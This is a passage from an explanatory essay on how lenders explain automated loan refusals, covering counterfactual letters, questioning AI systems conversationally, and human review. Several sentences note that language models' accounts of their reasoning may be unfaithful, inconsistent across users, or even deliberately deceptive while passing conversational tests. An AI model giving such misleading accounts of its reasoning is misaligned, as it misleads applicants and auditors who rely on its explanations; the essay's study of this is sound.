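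The lender truthfully writes that she would have been accepted with an income of €36,000. She would also have been accepted with no debt, with two more years in her job, or with an address outside the district, and the lender can choose which of these to mention. Even if the lender had to mention the smallest change, somebody would have to decide whether €6,000 of income is a bigger change than two years of work. By mentioning only income, the lender also conceals that a neighbour across the district boundary with identical finances got the loan. The letter probably wouldn't satisfy the Court either, because she still can't tell that the lender used her address.

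The advice may not work. If she finds a new job that pays €36,000, her years in the current job go back to zero, and her score is 48 again. The counterfactual held everything else fixed, which she couldn't do. This is one reason Vredenburgh wants people to have the rule itself, along with information about real causes.

Even if the lender disclosed all four counterfactuals, she would learn only where it had drawn the line. To judge whether the district penalty is fair, she would need the lender's reasons for it and perhaps figures on whom it affects, which might show that it falls mostly on one ethnic group. Other methods have a related limitation. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that, for mathematical reasons, people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong.

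### Questions and answers

An applicant could learn much more by asking questions than by reading the one answer in a letter. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, argue on the website of Warwick Business School that explanation happens between agents and doesn't have to come from inside a system. People can't inspect each other's neurons and often make up reasons for what they did. They get along because they test what others tell them, by asking about hypothetical cases and pointing out contradictions. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way.

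An articulate AI might satisfy much of this. The applicant could ask what would have happened if she had no debt, or if she lived at her neighbour's address, and would soon discover the district penalty that the letter left out.

The answers may not be faithful, since language models' accounts of their own reasoning often leave out what influenced them. A lender's chatbot may also be a separate program from its scoring model, with no information about how that model works. Chater and Myers admit that a system could pass every conversational test and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive people, and they think studying its internal mechanisms still matters for safety. A lender can check an answer to a "what if" question by running the altered application through the model, but it can't confirm an answer to "why" through conversation alone.

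An applicant also cannot tell whether the chatbot gives other people different reasons. Queloz points out in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* that a language model's explanation may be inconsistent with its other outputs. *Explainability Through Systematicity* warns against an endlessly inventive AI that assures people, "If you don't like my principles, I have others." An auditor could look for such inconsistencies by comparing thousands of conversations.

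People who give a reason for a decision often regulate their later behaviour by it, which a chatbot may not do. A loan officer who tells one applicant that an income of €30,000 is too low will find it awkward to lend to the next person who earns the same. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* therefore rejects the claim that AI and human decision-making are equally opaque.

A bank could uphold its system's refusal of a loan only if a reviewer agrees that the stated ground is true and sufficient. The applicant could then dispute that ground, or try to fix the problem before applying again next year, even if something else had lowered her score. But most files contain some weakness. If the system flagged mainly people from one district, the reviewer might find an acceptable ground for refusing nearly all of them, while applicants elsewhere with the same weaknesses got their loans because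 nobody had checked their files.
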